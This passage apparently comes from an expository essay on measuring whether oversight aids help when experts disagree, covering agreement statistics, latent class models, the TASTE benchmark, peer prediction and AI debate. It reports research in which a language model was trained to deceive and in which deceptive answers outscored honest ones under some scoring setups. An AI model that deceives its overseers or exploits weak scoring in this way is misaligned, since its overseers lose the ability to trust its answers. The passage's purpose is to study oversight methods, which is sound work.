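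Because the study surgeons differed so much, Alhaug and colleagues decided that they had no gold standard and did not calculate accuracy. They could have asked the two surgeons to settle their differences and then published an error rate for the register, as the ten-centre study did for its centres. That error rate alone would not have shown how much the surgeons initially disagreed.

Agreement is better on the findings that matter most for surgery. el Barzouhi, Vleggeert-Lankamp and colleagues (2013), in *Magnetic Resonance Imaging Interpretation in Patients with Sciatica*, had two neuroradiologists and a neurosurgeon read 389 scans of patients with severe leg pain. Each pair of readers agreed whether a herniated disc was more likely than not on 90% to 94% of scans, with kappas of 0.67 to 0.75. The two neuroradiologists saw a probable herniation in 87% and 84% of the scans, so they would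 have agreed on about 75% by chance, which is why 94% agreement gave a kappa of 0.75.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from different thresholds for reporting a finding. In the study by Doktor and colleagues, the radiologist reported findings at an average rate of 26%, compared with 40% and 44% for the two chiropractors. The three had practised on 15 scans and written a manual with rules such as grouping disc bulges of less than 3 mm with normal discs. A rule like that makes raters agree more often, but it doesn't help them find the source of a patient's pain.

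### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that two experts answer a yes-or-no question, that each is right with probability *p*, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right, which has probability *p*². They also agree when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to give. So

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If they agree on 77% of cases, *p* is about 0.87. (The value 0.13 also solves the equation, so the evaluator has to assume that the experts do better than a coin flip.)

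An aid that always led overseers to the right answer would then score only about 87% against one of these experts, since the expert is wrong on the other 13%. A score well above 87% would be suspicious, because an overseer can reach it only by repeating some of the expert's mistakes.

Mistakes in the key also shrink the uplift. If the overseer is right with probability *q* and errs independently of the expert, then

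score = *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*q*

Each point of real improvement in *q* therefore adds 2*p* − 1 points to the score.

| Agreement between experts (%) | Implied accuracy of each (%) | Measured uplift when the true uplift is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | 62 | 2.4 |
| 68 | 80 | 6.0 |
| 77 | 87 | 7.3 |
| 83 | 91 | 8.1 |

Independent mistakes by experts make a good aid look less useful than it is, but on average they don't make it look harmful. An evaluator can make up for them by using more cases or more experts.

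The calculation fails when some cases are harder than others. If both experts are always right on the easy half of the cases and guess on the hard half, they agree on 100% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones, or 75% overall. The formula converts 75% agreement into an estimated accuracy of 85%, but each expert is right only 75% of the time.

When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. So if they agree on 77% of cases, their average accuracy can't be higher than 77 + 23/2 = 88.5%, however their mistakes are related. It could be as low as 11.5%, if they were wrong every time they agreed. Agreement therefore puts a useful upper limit on accuracy but almost no lower limit, and the estimate of 87% is close to that upper limit.

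### Shared errors

Suppose two radiologists learned the same mistaken rule, which leads both to the wrong answer on 20 of 100 scans. On the other 80, each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree on all of the first 20 and on 82% of the other 80, or about 86 scans in total. A formula that assumes all their mistakes are unrelated would use this agreement to estimate their accuracy at 92%, but the true figure is 72%.

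An evaluator could score two aids by how often they agree with one of these radiologists. An aid that gives the correct answer on every scan would score 72%, because it agrees only on the 72 scans that the radiologist got right. An aid that applies the mistaken rule but is otherwise perfect would score 92%, because it also agrees on the 20 shared errors. The evaluator would therefore rank the worse aid higher, and collecting more scans would only increase the evaluator's confidence in that ranking.

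Errors of this kind are easy to make with back pain. In the study by el Barzouhi and colleagues, readers named the disc level and nerve root most likely to explain each patient's leg pain, without clinical information. They agreed very well, with kappas of 0.81 to 0.89. This shows that trained readers point to the same place on a scan, but not that the pain comes from there, because readers who all assume that the worst-looking disc is the painful one will agree whether or not the assumption is true. The assumption is more plausible for a disc pressing on a nerve than for the worn discs that also appear in people without pain.

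Raters can also agree because they relied on the same source. The Norwegian surgeons had the radiologist's written report when they reread the scans, as did the operating surgeons when they filled in the register. If the report mentioned a herniation, all three may have recorded one for that reason. The kappas of 0.72 to 0.76 for herniation may therefore overstate how well surgeons would agree if each had only the images.

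Adding a third or fourth rater helps only if the new rater doesn't share the earlier raters' habits. Latent class models, covered in the next section, have the same problem.

### TASTE

Some evaluators have no answer key and must rely entirely on agreement with experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Nobody can look up which of two proposals is better, so the paper scored each model by how often it preferred the proposal that an experienced researcher preferred.

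Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers worked on each question. They first scored the proposals alone and stated whether their confidence was weak, medium or strong. Then they split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair and revised their scores. The two pairs did not confer, so Baig and colleagues could check one pair's preferences against the other pair's scores.

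| Preferences included | Number | Agreement with the other pair (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion, any confidence | 370 | 53 |
| After discussion, any confidence | 353 | 49 |
| Before discussion, strong confidence | 76 | 59 |
| After discussion, strong confidence | 65 | 68 |
| The same, with scores at least two points apart | 19 | 83 |
| The same, for proposals on different questions | 147 | 79 |
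| Final benchmark | 92 | 77 |

The researchers' first judgements agreed barely more often than chance. Discussion alone did not improve agreement, and confidence alone improved it a little. Keeping only the preferences that a researcher felt strongly about after the discussion raised agreement from 53% to 68%. Averaging a confident researcher's first scores with their partner's gave 57%, so the discussion seems to have contributed something that averaging did not.

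For the 77% figure, Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points between the scores. Few pairs of proposals on the same question qualified, so they added pairs on different questions. They then limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one had appeared in 40 of the 166 candidate pairs. The 77% was calculated from 85 of the 92 final pairs, since the other seven were ties. Different random ways of applying the limit gave figures between 70% and 82%.

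For many pairs, no single researcher in the other group had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues combined one person's score for the first with another's for the second. They think this understates agreement slightly. In a shorter account of the work, they also report a stricter check that uses only researchers who scored both proposals. Agreement was 83%, but the check covered just 50 pairs.

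The formula puts the labels' accuracy at 87%, but it assumes equally accurate raters. Here, the people who supplied the labels had to be confident, while the people who checked them did not. If the checkers were right 80% of the time, the labels would have to be right 95% of the time to produce 77% agreement. The same 77% agreement is therefore compatible with a top score of either 87% or 95% for a perfect judge, even before accounting for shared errors. All ten researchers came through two organisations, which makes shared views likely.

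The labels also come from fewer people than the design suggests. Three researchers supplied 79 of the 92, including 38 from one of them, so a model's score mainly measures agreement with those three.

A model's measured agreement with experts can depend heavily on which expert is chosen. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had a small language model predict the scores that nine experts gave to business proposals. Without any examples, it matched one expert's exact score 34% of the time and another's only 2%. Giving the model the experts' descriptions of their own criteria reduced its agreement with seven of the nine. The researchers suspect that the experts relied partly on tacit knowledge that their descriptions left out, and argue that a single stable standard may not exist for such tasks.

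Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, which scored between 41% and 60%. The best, Claude Fable 5, scored 17 points below the researchers and narrowly above chance. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about plus or minus ten points. When Baig and colleagues removed the four most frequent proposals, 52 pairs remained. On those pairs, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers scored 70%.

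Several features of the test make it hard to read the gap as a lack of judgement. The researchers had discussed their scores with a colleague, while each model worked alone. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, even though everyone was instructed not to. Hiding the question raised five models' scores by an average of 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals addressed the same question. The wording of the task also affected the ranking. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% when it had to predict the researchers' preferences and 62% when it gave its own.

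The lowest score, 41% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, is below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. This may be due to chance on a small test, or the model's preferences may be opposed to the researchers'. Agreement alone can't show whether a model that disagrees with these researchers has better or worse judgement than they do.

### Keeping only the agreed cases

A good argument supports filtering. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. The percentages are rough because a model did the sorting, but they suggest that many disagreements had little to do with the merits of the proposals.

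| Main cause of the disagreement | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise | 23 |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21 |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17 |
| One researcher did not know of earlier work | 9 |
| Both found the text confusing | 6 |
| Uncertainty about how well the proposal answered its question | 5 |
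| Other | 19 |

About a third of the disagreements between experts came from misreadings, confusing text or gaps in knowledge. An evaluator who leaves the resulting mistakes in the answer key penalises an aid for failing to reproduce them. But 44% of the disagreements came from different expectations or priorities, and an overseer would most want help with these. Keeping only the cases where experts agree removes both kinds of disagreement. In the comparisons between proposals on the same question, this filter kept 19 of 353 preferences.

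In the invented injection example from the previous section, the aid raised correct decisions from 35 to 47 among the 50 patients on whom the two answer keys agreed, an uplift of 24 percentage points. An evaluator who kept only those patients would report a clear success and leave out the 18 patients on whom the keys disagreed and who, because of the aid, no longer received an injection.

Filtering doesn't even guarantee agreement. In 16 of the 92 TASTE pairs, most of the researchers who checked the label preferred the other proposal.

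It would be better to treat the causes of disagreement separately. An evaluator can send misread or confusing cases back to the experts, rewriting them where necessary, then keep the cases that are still disputed and report them separately from the agreed ones. If the evaluator does filter out disputed cases, they should report the share removed alongside the score.

### False consensus

Experts can also remove disagreement themselves by discussing a case until they agree on one answer. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on such discussion in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. This is the mental-health study in which one expert gave 92% of the responses the same mark for handling boundaries. Three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses on eight qualities, from empathy to the severity of possible harm.

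The study measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. Researchers usually want at least 0.40, but the values ranged from 0.09 for boundaries to 0.30 for active listening. The psychiatrists differed more over responses that risked encouraging suicidal thoughts than over responses about ADHD (an average deviation of 0.60 points against 0.46 on the five-point scale). Keeping only the cases where experts agree would therefore tend to retain the ADHD cases and discard some of the most dangerous ones.

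Jafari and colleagues give three reasons why more discussion would not resolve the psychiatrists' disagreement. First, the psychiatrists had already practised using the scale together, and after a longer session their ratings might have reflected conformity to the group instead of independent judgement. Second, interviews showed that they held different views of good care. One looked first for harm, another asked whether the user would go on to seek help, and the third looked for cultural context and an explicit reminder that the system was not a professional. Third, adjudication assumes that there is a right answer. Without one, it can create a false consensus that hides legitimate differences. Averaging has a similar defect, since a response rated 4 by one psychiatrist and 2 by another averages 3, a rating neither would defend.

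The interviews make this persuasive for boundaries, where the ratings differed in a consistent direction, but it is less certain for the other qualities. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study can't show how often they would have rated the same response differently a week later. The study also did not test adjudication.

TASTE partly tests whether discussion produces only conformity, because it compared people who had discussed a case with people who had not been in the conversation. If discussion had only made each pair conform, agreement with the other pair should not have risen. It rose from 59% to 68% among confident researchers, but fell from 56% to 46% among those with weak confidence and from 49% to 42% among those with medium confidence. Talking to a colleague may have shown researchers which of their opinions deserved confidence, without improving the opinions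 much overall. The confident group was also small, so the rise may be partly luck.

An evaluator who wants experts to discuss cases can borrow this design by having two groups discuss the same cases separately and comparing their conclusions. If the groups disagree, the consensus within each one was not evidence of correctness. If they agree, pressure within a group is unlikely to be the reason, although both groups may share an error from their training.

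Where the groups still disagree, Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their clinical approach in advance and separating their ratings by approach. Each approach could then have its own answer key, like the conflicting guidelines on injections.

### Agreement that the aid creates

An aid can raise agreement simply because everyone follows it. In a hypothetical example, two radiologists judge whether a spinal canal is too narrow. Working alone, each is right on 70% of scans, and their mistakes are unrelated. A program then shows them both its verdict, which is also right 70% of the time. Each radiologist adopts the verdict on a random 80% of scans and decides independently on the rest.

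| | Without the program | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each radiologist | 70% | 70% |
| Agreement between them | 58% | 85% |
| Kappa, if findings are evenly split | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy that the formula would imply | 70% | 92% |

The program has raised agreement between the radiologists from slight to substantial, by the usual labels, but they make as many mistakes as before, now on the same scans. This can leave patients worse off, because a second radiologist is less likely to catch an error when the program has misled both of them.

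A study that reports higher kappas among readers who use an AI program has shown that the program makes them more consistent with one another. Consistency has some value, for instance in a register or a trial where researchers need readers to apply one definition. The study needs other evidence to show that the readers have also become more accurate.

Comparing the radiologists with an outside expert gives a better answer, provided that the expert doesn't see the program's verdicts. Each radiologist in the example agrees 65% of the time with an independent expert who is right 87% of the time. This figure is the same with and without the program, so the measured uplift is correctly zero. If the expert starts using the program the way the radiologists do, agreement rises to 86%. The evaluator would report an uplift of about 21 points, although the radiologists have not improved and the expert's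 accuracy has dropped from 87% to 73%.

The experts who write the answer key should work without the aid, and preferably without any similar system, though this will become harder to arrange as such systems spread through ordinary practice. This precaution doesn't completely solve the problem, because a program trained on radiologists' past reports learns their habits, and its verdicts will then match those of unaided radiologists even on the scans they tend to misread.

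An evaluator can check for copying without knowing any correct answers. The evaluator shows some pairs of overseers the same advice on each case, and shows other pairs advice from two different programs of similar quality. In the example, radiologists who saw the same verdicts would agree on 85% of scans. If each saw verdicts from a different program, and the programs' mistakes were unrelated, agreement would fall back to 58%. A large drop in agreement means much of the agreement comes from the shared advice. A small drop is harder to interpret, because two programs that learned from the same reports may give the same wrong answers.

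## Estimating accuracy without an answer key

How often two experts agree limits how accurate they can be on average, but it can't show which of them is better. A third rater can help. If A often agrees with both B and C, while B and C agree less often with each other, A is probably the most accurate of the three. Statisticians have built this idea into models that estimate each rater's error rates from the answers alone.

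### Latent class models

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates when nobody knows the patient's true condition. In one example, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. The model takes each rater's answers for each patient and treats the true answer as a hidden category, or latent class. It then estimates how common each category is and how often each rater mistakes one category for another.

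The calculation goes in a loop:

1. Guess the true answer for each patient, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and work out each rater's error rates.
3. Use those error rates to revise the guesses, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate. A revised guess is a probability, such as an 85% chance that the patient is fit for surgery.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

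This procedure is the EM algorithm of the paper's title, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure".

The loop can give a unique answer only if the data contain at least as many independent counts as there are unknowns. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, worked this out for yes-or-no questions. Each rater has two unknown error rates, one for false alarms and one for missed cases, and the share of cases whose true answer is yes is also unknown. With three raters, there are seven unknowns. Three raters can answer in eight patterns, and because the total number of cases is fixed, seven of the eight counts are independent, which matches the number of unknowns.

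| Design | Unknowns | Independent counts |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, one population | 5 | 3 |
| Three raters, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four raters, one population | 9 | 15 |
| Two raters, two populations | 6 | 6 |

The last row shows the design from *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980). Two raters are enough if they judge two populations and the condition is more common in one than in the other. Most disagreements between the raters come from false alarms in the population where few people have the condition, and from missed cases in the population where many do. The method assumes that each rater's error rates are the same in both populations.

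Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second were infected, and that one test missed 3.4% of cases and the other 3.1%. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been proved by bacterial culture, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3% respectively. These rates match the estimates well, although the 362 patients came from the same sanatorium study as the second group.

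The assumption of constant error rates may be harder to defend for back pain. An evaluator could compare scans from general practice with scans from a surgical clinic, but the narrowed spinal canals on the clinic's scans are likely to be more severe and easier to see, so readers would miss fewer of them.

As with the agreement formula in the previous section, the evaluator has to assume that the raters do better than chance. Otherwise, the same data could equally well come from three raters who are usually right about a rare condition or three who are usually wrong about a common one.

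Even when the estimates have a unique solution, they can be imprecise. Walter and Irwig analysed 1,692 chest X-rays of asbestos workers, which three experienced readers had checked for thickening of the lining around the lungs.

| Reader | Cases missed, % (standard error) | False alarms, % (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5 (11.2) | 1.1 (0.4) |
| 2 | 35.6 (17.1) | 3.5 (0.5) |
| 3 | 25.1 (11.9) | 1.0 (0.3) |

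The model estimated that 5.4% of the men, or about 90, had the condition. This small number is why the estimates for missed cases are so uncertain. An evaluator who wanted to detect a ten-point increase in the share of cases found would need far more than 90 positive cases.

### The arithmetic with three raters

The simplest case shows where the estimates come from. Suppose that raters A, B and C answer yes-or-no questions, that each errs equally often on true yeses and true noes, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Code a yes as +1 and a no as −1. Give each rater a quality score:

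quality = 2 × accuracy − 1

A rater who is always right has a quality of 1, and one who guesses has a quality of 0.

Now multiply two raters' votes on the same case. The product is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree, so its mean is 2 × agreement − 1, which the evaluator can calculate without knowing any true answers. If the mistakes are unrelated, this mean also equals the product of the two quality scores. Suppose the agreement rates are 80% for A and B, 74% for A and C, and 70% for B and C. Writing *a*, *b* and *c* for the quality scores,

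*ab* = 0.60, *ac* = 0.48, *bc* = 0.40

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only *a*:

*a*² = (0.60 × 0.48) / 0.40 = 0.72

So *a* is about 0.85 and A's accuracy is about 92%. The same steps give about 85% for B and 78% for C.

Suppose next that A and B attended the same course and now make many of their mistakes on the same cases. Neither has become more accurate, but their agreement rises from 80% to 90%. Their agreement with C stays the same. The product *ab* is now 0.80, and

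*a*² = (0.80 × 0.48) / 0.40 = 0.96

| Rater | True accuracy (%) | Estimate, unrelated mistakes (%) | Estimate, A and B share mistakes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 92 | 99 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 91 |
| C | 78 | 78 | 74 |

A now looks almost perfect, while C, the only rater whose mistakes are independent, looks worse than before. Walter and Irwig warned of this effect, and it may have occurred in their own X-ray study, where reader 2 had the highest error rates. They noted that the results would also fit correlated errors between readers 1 and 3.

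The three agreement rates can't reveal the problem, because solving for three unknowns uses all three equations and leaves none to check the result. Adding a fourth rater, D, makes a check possible. If D is right 80% of the time and makes unrelated mistakes, the evaluator can calculate A's accuracy from A, C and D, leaving out B. The result is 92%, while A, B and C still give 99%. Here the gap shows that some of the mistakes are related. In practice, the check may miss a moderate correlation, and a gap can also have other causes, such as raters who improve as they go along.

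### An overseer who copies the aid

Using the aid as one of the three raters, alongside the overseer and one expert, saves the cost of a second expert but violates the model's main assumption, because an overseer who follows the aid repeats its mistakes.

Suppose that the overseer, the aid and the expert are each right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Each pair then agrees on 68% of cases, and the model correctly estimates all three accuracies at 80%. Now suppose the overseer sees the aid's answers and copies them on a random half of the cases. The overseer's accuracy is still 80%, so the true uplift is zero, but agreement with the aid rises to 84%.

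| | True accuracy (%) | Estimate before copying (%) | Estimate after copying (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | 80 | 80 | 91 |
| Aid | 80 | 80 | 91 |
| Expert | 80 | 80 | 72 |

The evaluator would report an uplift of 11 points, and might also conclude that the expert was the weakest of the three.

The solution is to keep the aid off the panel and pay for the second expert. If both experts work without the aid, as recommended in the previous section, and the aid hasn't learned their mistakes, the estimate stays at 80%. For the same reason, a panel should never include two overseers who used the same aid.

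### What the model treats as true

A latent class model can't detect a mistaken rule, like the one in the previous section, if every rater learned it. Suppose the rule gives the right answer on 80% of scans and each radiologist accidentally departs from it on 10%. The model will estimate each radiologist's accuracy at 90%, which is how often they follow the rule, but their actual accuracy is 74%. The check with a fourth rater finds nothing wrong, because the radiologists' accidental departures from the rule are unrelated.

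The model produces a single answer even when no single true answer exists. Suppose an evaluator asks three pain specialists and one general internist which patients should have a spinal injection. If the three specialists mostly agree, the model will probably treat their shared view as the truth and give the internist a low accuracy estimate. With three internists and one pain specialist, the specialist would probably get the low estimate instead. The evaluator's choice of whom to invite therefore determines which view dominates, though the estimates can still show how consistently each person applies that view.

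Borderline cases cause a milder problem. Canal narrowing is a matter of degree, but a model with two categories has to label each patient "narrowed" or "not narrowed". Walter and Irwig pointed out that raters tend to err together on patients near the boundary, which again makes them look too accurate. For such findings, it may be better to measure the width of the canal than to estimate how accurately raters classify it.

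### Logical limits

One recent method avoids assumptions about how mistakes are related. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, asks only which levels of accuracy are possible, given the answers that the experts gave. The previous section used the simplest case: two people who disagree on a yes-or-no question can't both be right. The paper extends this to questions with more answers, as follows:

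1. Count how often each expert gave each answer.
2. List every possible make-up of the answer key, meaning how many times each answer is correct.
3. For each make-up, find the highest accuracy that each expert could have.
4. If no make-up lets all the experts reach a required standard, raise an alarm.

In the paper's example, two graders judge 25 pairs of chatbot replies. For each pair, each grader chooses one of three answers: the first reply is better, the second is better, or they tie. One grader is GPT-4, and the other is the combined vote of the researchers who created the data.

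| Grader | First better | Second better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

Whatever the right answers are, GPT-4 and the researchers can't both be more than two-thirds right on each of the three answers. GPT-4 chose "first" only four times, so for both graders to be that accurate, the key could contain "first" at most five times. With six, GPT-4 could get at most four right, which is exactly two-thirds. By the same reasoning, the key could contain "second" at most 14 times, because the researchers chose it ten times, and "tie" at most four times, because GPT-4 chose it three times. These limits add up to 23, but there were 25 comparisons.

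Corrada-Emmanuel reports a lower limit and concludes that an alarm set anywhere above 46% would go off. The counts don't seem to support this. If the correct answer were "first" six times, "second" 15 times and "tie" four times, both graders could be right at least two-thirds of the time on each of the three answers, and an alarm set at 50% would not go off.

The method is weakest when experts agree, because even complete agreement doesn't show whether they are all right or all wrong. If an overseer copies the aid's answers, comparing the two will therefore never reveal an error.

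The result remains meaningful when there may be no true answer, because it applies to every possible key. In the invented injection example, the two answer keys differed on 50 of 100 patients. If one doctor follows the first key exactly and another follows the second, their average accuracy can't exceed 75% under any key. As Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges, logic can't establish whether a correct key exists. The paper proposes that researchers who build a key from disagreeing experts should always publish the highest accuracy that the disagreement allows. This would take little work and would show readers how much confidence the key deserves.

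### Specialists who can only rule answers out

A cardiologist may be able to tell that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such partial judgements to estimate an AI system's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Each answer option belongs to a different specialist's field. For each question, the evaluator picks a specialist at random and asks whether the correct answer lies in their field. If the specialist says yes, the evaluator learns the correct answer. Otherwise, the evaluator can rule out one option.

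To turn the rule-outs into an accuracy estimate, the evaluator counts how often the system chose an answer that a specialist had ruled out. A correct system never does this. If there are *k* possible answers and the system is wrong, a randomly chosen wrong answer matches the system's choice once in *k* − 1 times. So

accuracy = 1 − (*k* − 1) × share of ruled-out answers chosen

With four options, a system that chose the ruled-out answer on 10% of questions has an estimated accuracy of 1 − 3 × 0.10 = 70%.

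A rule-out contains less information than a full answer, so the evaluator needs more of them. To match the precision of *n* full answers, the number required is

*n* × (1 + (*k* − 2) / accuracy)

For four options and 70% accuracy, 386 rule-outs are worth 100 full answers. For 16 options and 20% accuracy, it takes 7,100.

Yin and colleagues tested the method with small OpenAI models. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, rule-outs alone gave an accuracy estimate of 90.6%, compared with 92.7% from the full answer key. For sorting Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, the dataset was too small for a reliable estimate. Rule-outs gave 11%, with a typical error of 16 points, and full answers gave 19%. Combining the two kinds of answer, with more weight on the more precise one, gave 18%.

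No specialists took part in these tests. The researchers generated the rule-outs from the known answers, so every one was correct. Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula multiplies their effect. If 5% of rule-outs wrongly excluded the correct answer, a perfect system would choose a ruled-out answer 5% of the time. Its estimated accuracy would be 85% with four options and 25% with 16.

For back pain, the options might be the structures that can cause it, such as a disc, a facet joint or a sacroiliac joint. If a doctor numbs the sacroiliac joint and the pain continues, the doctor could rule that joint out. But the reliability of these numbing injections is itself disputed. The formula also assumes exactly one correct answer, and a patient may have more than one painful structure.

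Yin and colleagues say that rule-outs can't be reliably defined when the truth is ambiguous. That may be too pessimistic where experts disagree about the best option but agree that some options are bad. Suppose two of four treatments are defensible, and specialists rule out one of the other two. Someone who chose at random would pick the ruled-out treatment 25% of the time. The formula would give 1 − 3 × 0.25 = 25%, although half of the choices were defensible. With two bad options instead of three, the correct multiplier is 2, which gives 50%. The corrected figure estimates how often the choices are defensible, even without a single best treatment, provided that the experts agree on how many treatments are defensible.

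### Peer prediction

Qiu, Carroll and Allen explained peer prediction in a talk using a puzzle about a coin that rolls around the edge of a circle three times as wide. The coin turns four times before it gets back to its starting point, but most people say three. When the question appeared in a US college entrance exam in 1982, the examiners got it wrong. People who know that the answer is four can usually guess that others will say three, but people who say three don't expect anyone to say four. An evaluator can therefore recognise the better-informed person by checking who predicts the other's answer, even if the evaluator can't solve the puzzle and most of the group is wrong.

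Simply asking people to predict each other leaves room for cheating, since someone could predict well and then lie about their own answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, therefore score only the answers. Their method uses several AI systems that answer the question and a separate language model, the predictor, which may be much weaker:

1. The predictor estimates how likely it is that system B would give the answer it gave.
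2. The predictor reads system A's answer and makes the estimate again.
3. A's score is the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first. If the probability doubled, A gains about 0.69, and if it halved, A loses the same amount.
4. The evaluator repeats this for every pair of systems and averages the scores.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning that a participant who expects everyone else to be honest can't gain by lying. The proof assumes that all participants start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. With a large and varied group, the result holds approximately even when participants' beliefs differ.

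The experiments used about 37,000 questions and models that are now old. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then restored most of its lost accuracy by training it on peer-prediction scores from a predictor with only 135 million parameters. Weak predictors often worked better than strong ones. The correlation between scores and correct answers was 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter predictor and −0.16 with a seven-billion-parameter one. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong predictor can work out the answer alone and needs the participants less. This may explain a weak correlation, but not a negative one. They advise choosing the predictor by testing candidates on questions with known answers, so the method still needs a small answer key.

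The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy also varied by subject. Across topics, it was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the method resists deception better in scientific subjects because participants' starting beliefs differ less there. If so, the method is least reliable for questions on which experts belong to different schools of thought.

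It can also fail if too many participants are wrong in the same way. In one test with four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once half or more of them were deceptive. With a much weaker predictor, honest answers still scored higher when the participants were evenly split, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Similarly, if a specialist knows something that nobody else knows, that knowledge doesn't raise their score, because it doesn't help to predict anyone's answer.

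Copying can also raise the scores without improving accuracy. The two radiologists in the previous section were right on 70% of scans with or without a program, but their agreement rose from 58% to 85% when they both followed it. If yes and no are equally common and the predictor has learned how often the two agree, each radiologist's expected score rises about twentyfold, from about 0.013 to 0.27.

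A high peer prediction score can be evidence that people are reporting their views honestly and in informative detail, even where no true answer exists. An evaluator could use peer prediction to discourage experts from giving careless or evasive opinions about injections, but it would not show whose opinion was right.

### Probabilities as the answer key

Instead of choosing one answer, an evaluator can keep the disagreement in the key. If three of five radiologists see a finding on a scan, the key records a 60% probability instead of a yes. Overseers also state a probability, and lose points for its distance from the key. A common penalty is the square of that distance:

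| Overseer's stated probability (%) | Penalty if 60% of the panel said yes | Penalty if 100% said yes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

This scoring has an advantage over a majority vote, which would give full marks to an overseer who was certain of a yes on a scan that divided the panel. Under the probability key, an aid that makes people overconfident about disputed scans would lose points. But an overseer who knows nothing and always states 50% loses only 0.01 on such a scan, so disputed cases do little to separate skilled overseers from unskilled ones, whichever key the evaluator uses.

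*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* makes this objection to probability keys and recommends reporting results separately by how strongly the experts agreed. The study compared three radiologists with several AI models on 500 chest X-rays. Five other radiologists set the key by majority vote. One task was to say whether the X-ray showed a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker.

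| Votes of the five radiologists | X-rays | Accuracy of other radiologists (%) | Accuracy of GPT-5.1 (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 50 | 67 | 60 | 7 |
| 4 to 1 | 105 | 90 | 76 | 14 |
| 5 to 0 | 345 | 98 | 72 | 26 |
| All | 500 | 93 | 72 | 21 |

The model seems almost as good as the radiologists on the most disputed X-rays but is far behind on the undisputed ones. The gap doesn't always widen this way. For enlarged hearts, it stayed between 8 and 10 points in all three groups, although it was much larger on the undisputed X-rays by a measure that gives more weight to finding the rare positive cases.

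Five votes are also too few to measure a probability well. If 60% of all radiologists would say yes to a scan, the majority of a five-person panel will still say no almost a third of the time. A larger panel would fix this, but few studies could afford one for every case.

The meaning of the 60% depends on the question. A pacemaker is either there or not, so the 60% can serve as a rough estimate of the chance that the finding is real. When the question is whether a patient should have a spinal injection, the 60% is only the share of the panel that would recommend one. An evaluator can still test whether an aid helps overseers judge more accurately how opinion is divided. Knowing this may help a patient decide whether to seek a second opinion. But the division of opinion, like any answer key for injections, depends on whether the panel comes from pain clinics or general medicine.

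## Testing the aid where part of the answer is known

Pain specialists and general internists who disagree about spinal injections would still both send a patient with an infected vertebra to hospital, and both can look up how many people took part in a trial. An evaluator can therefore test an aid on undisputed questions like these, or plant errors in the material and see whether overseers find them. Either method supplies an answer key, so the evaluator can calculate uplift in the usual way. The evaluator must then argue that an aid that helps on these tests will also help on the disputed questions, and that argument is much less secure than the measurement.

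### Debate between AI systems

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as an oversight aid in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model judges which is right. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

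*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 human judges in total. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of one true and one false statement on ten subjects, including supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Each judge chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

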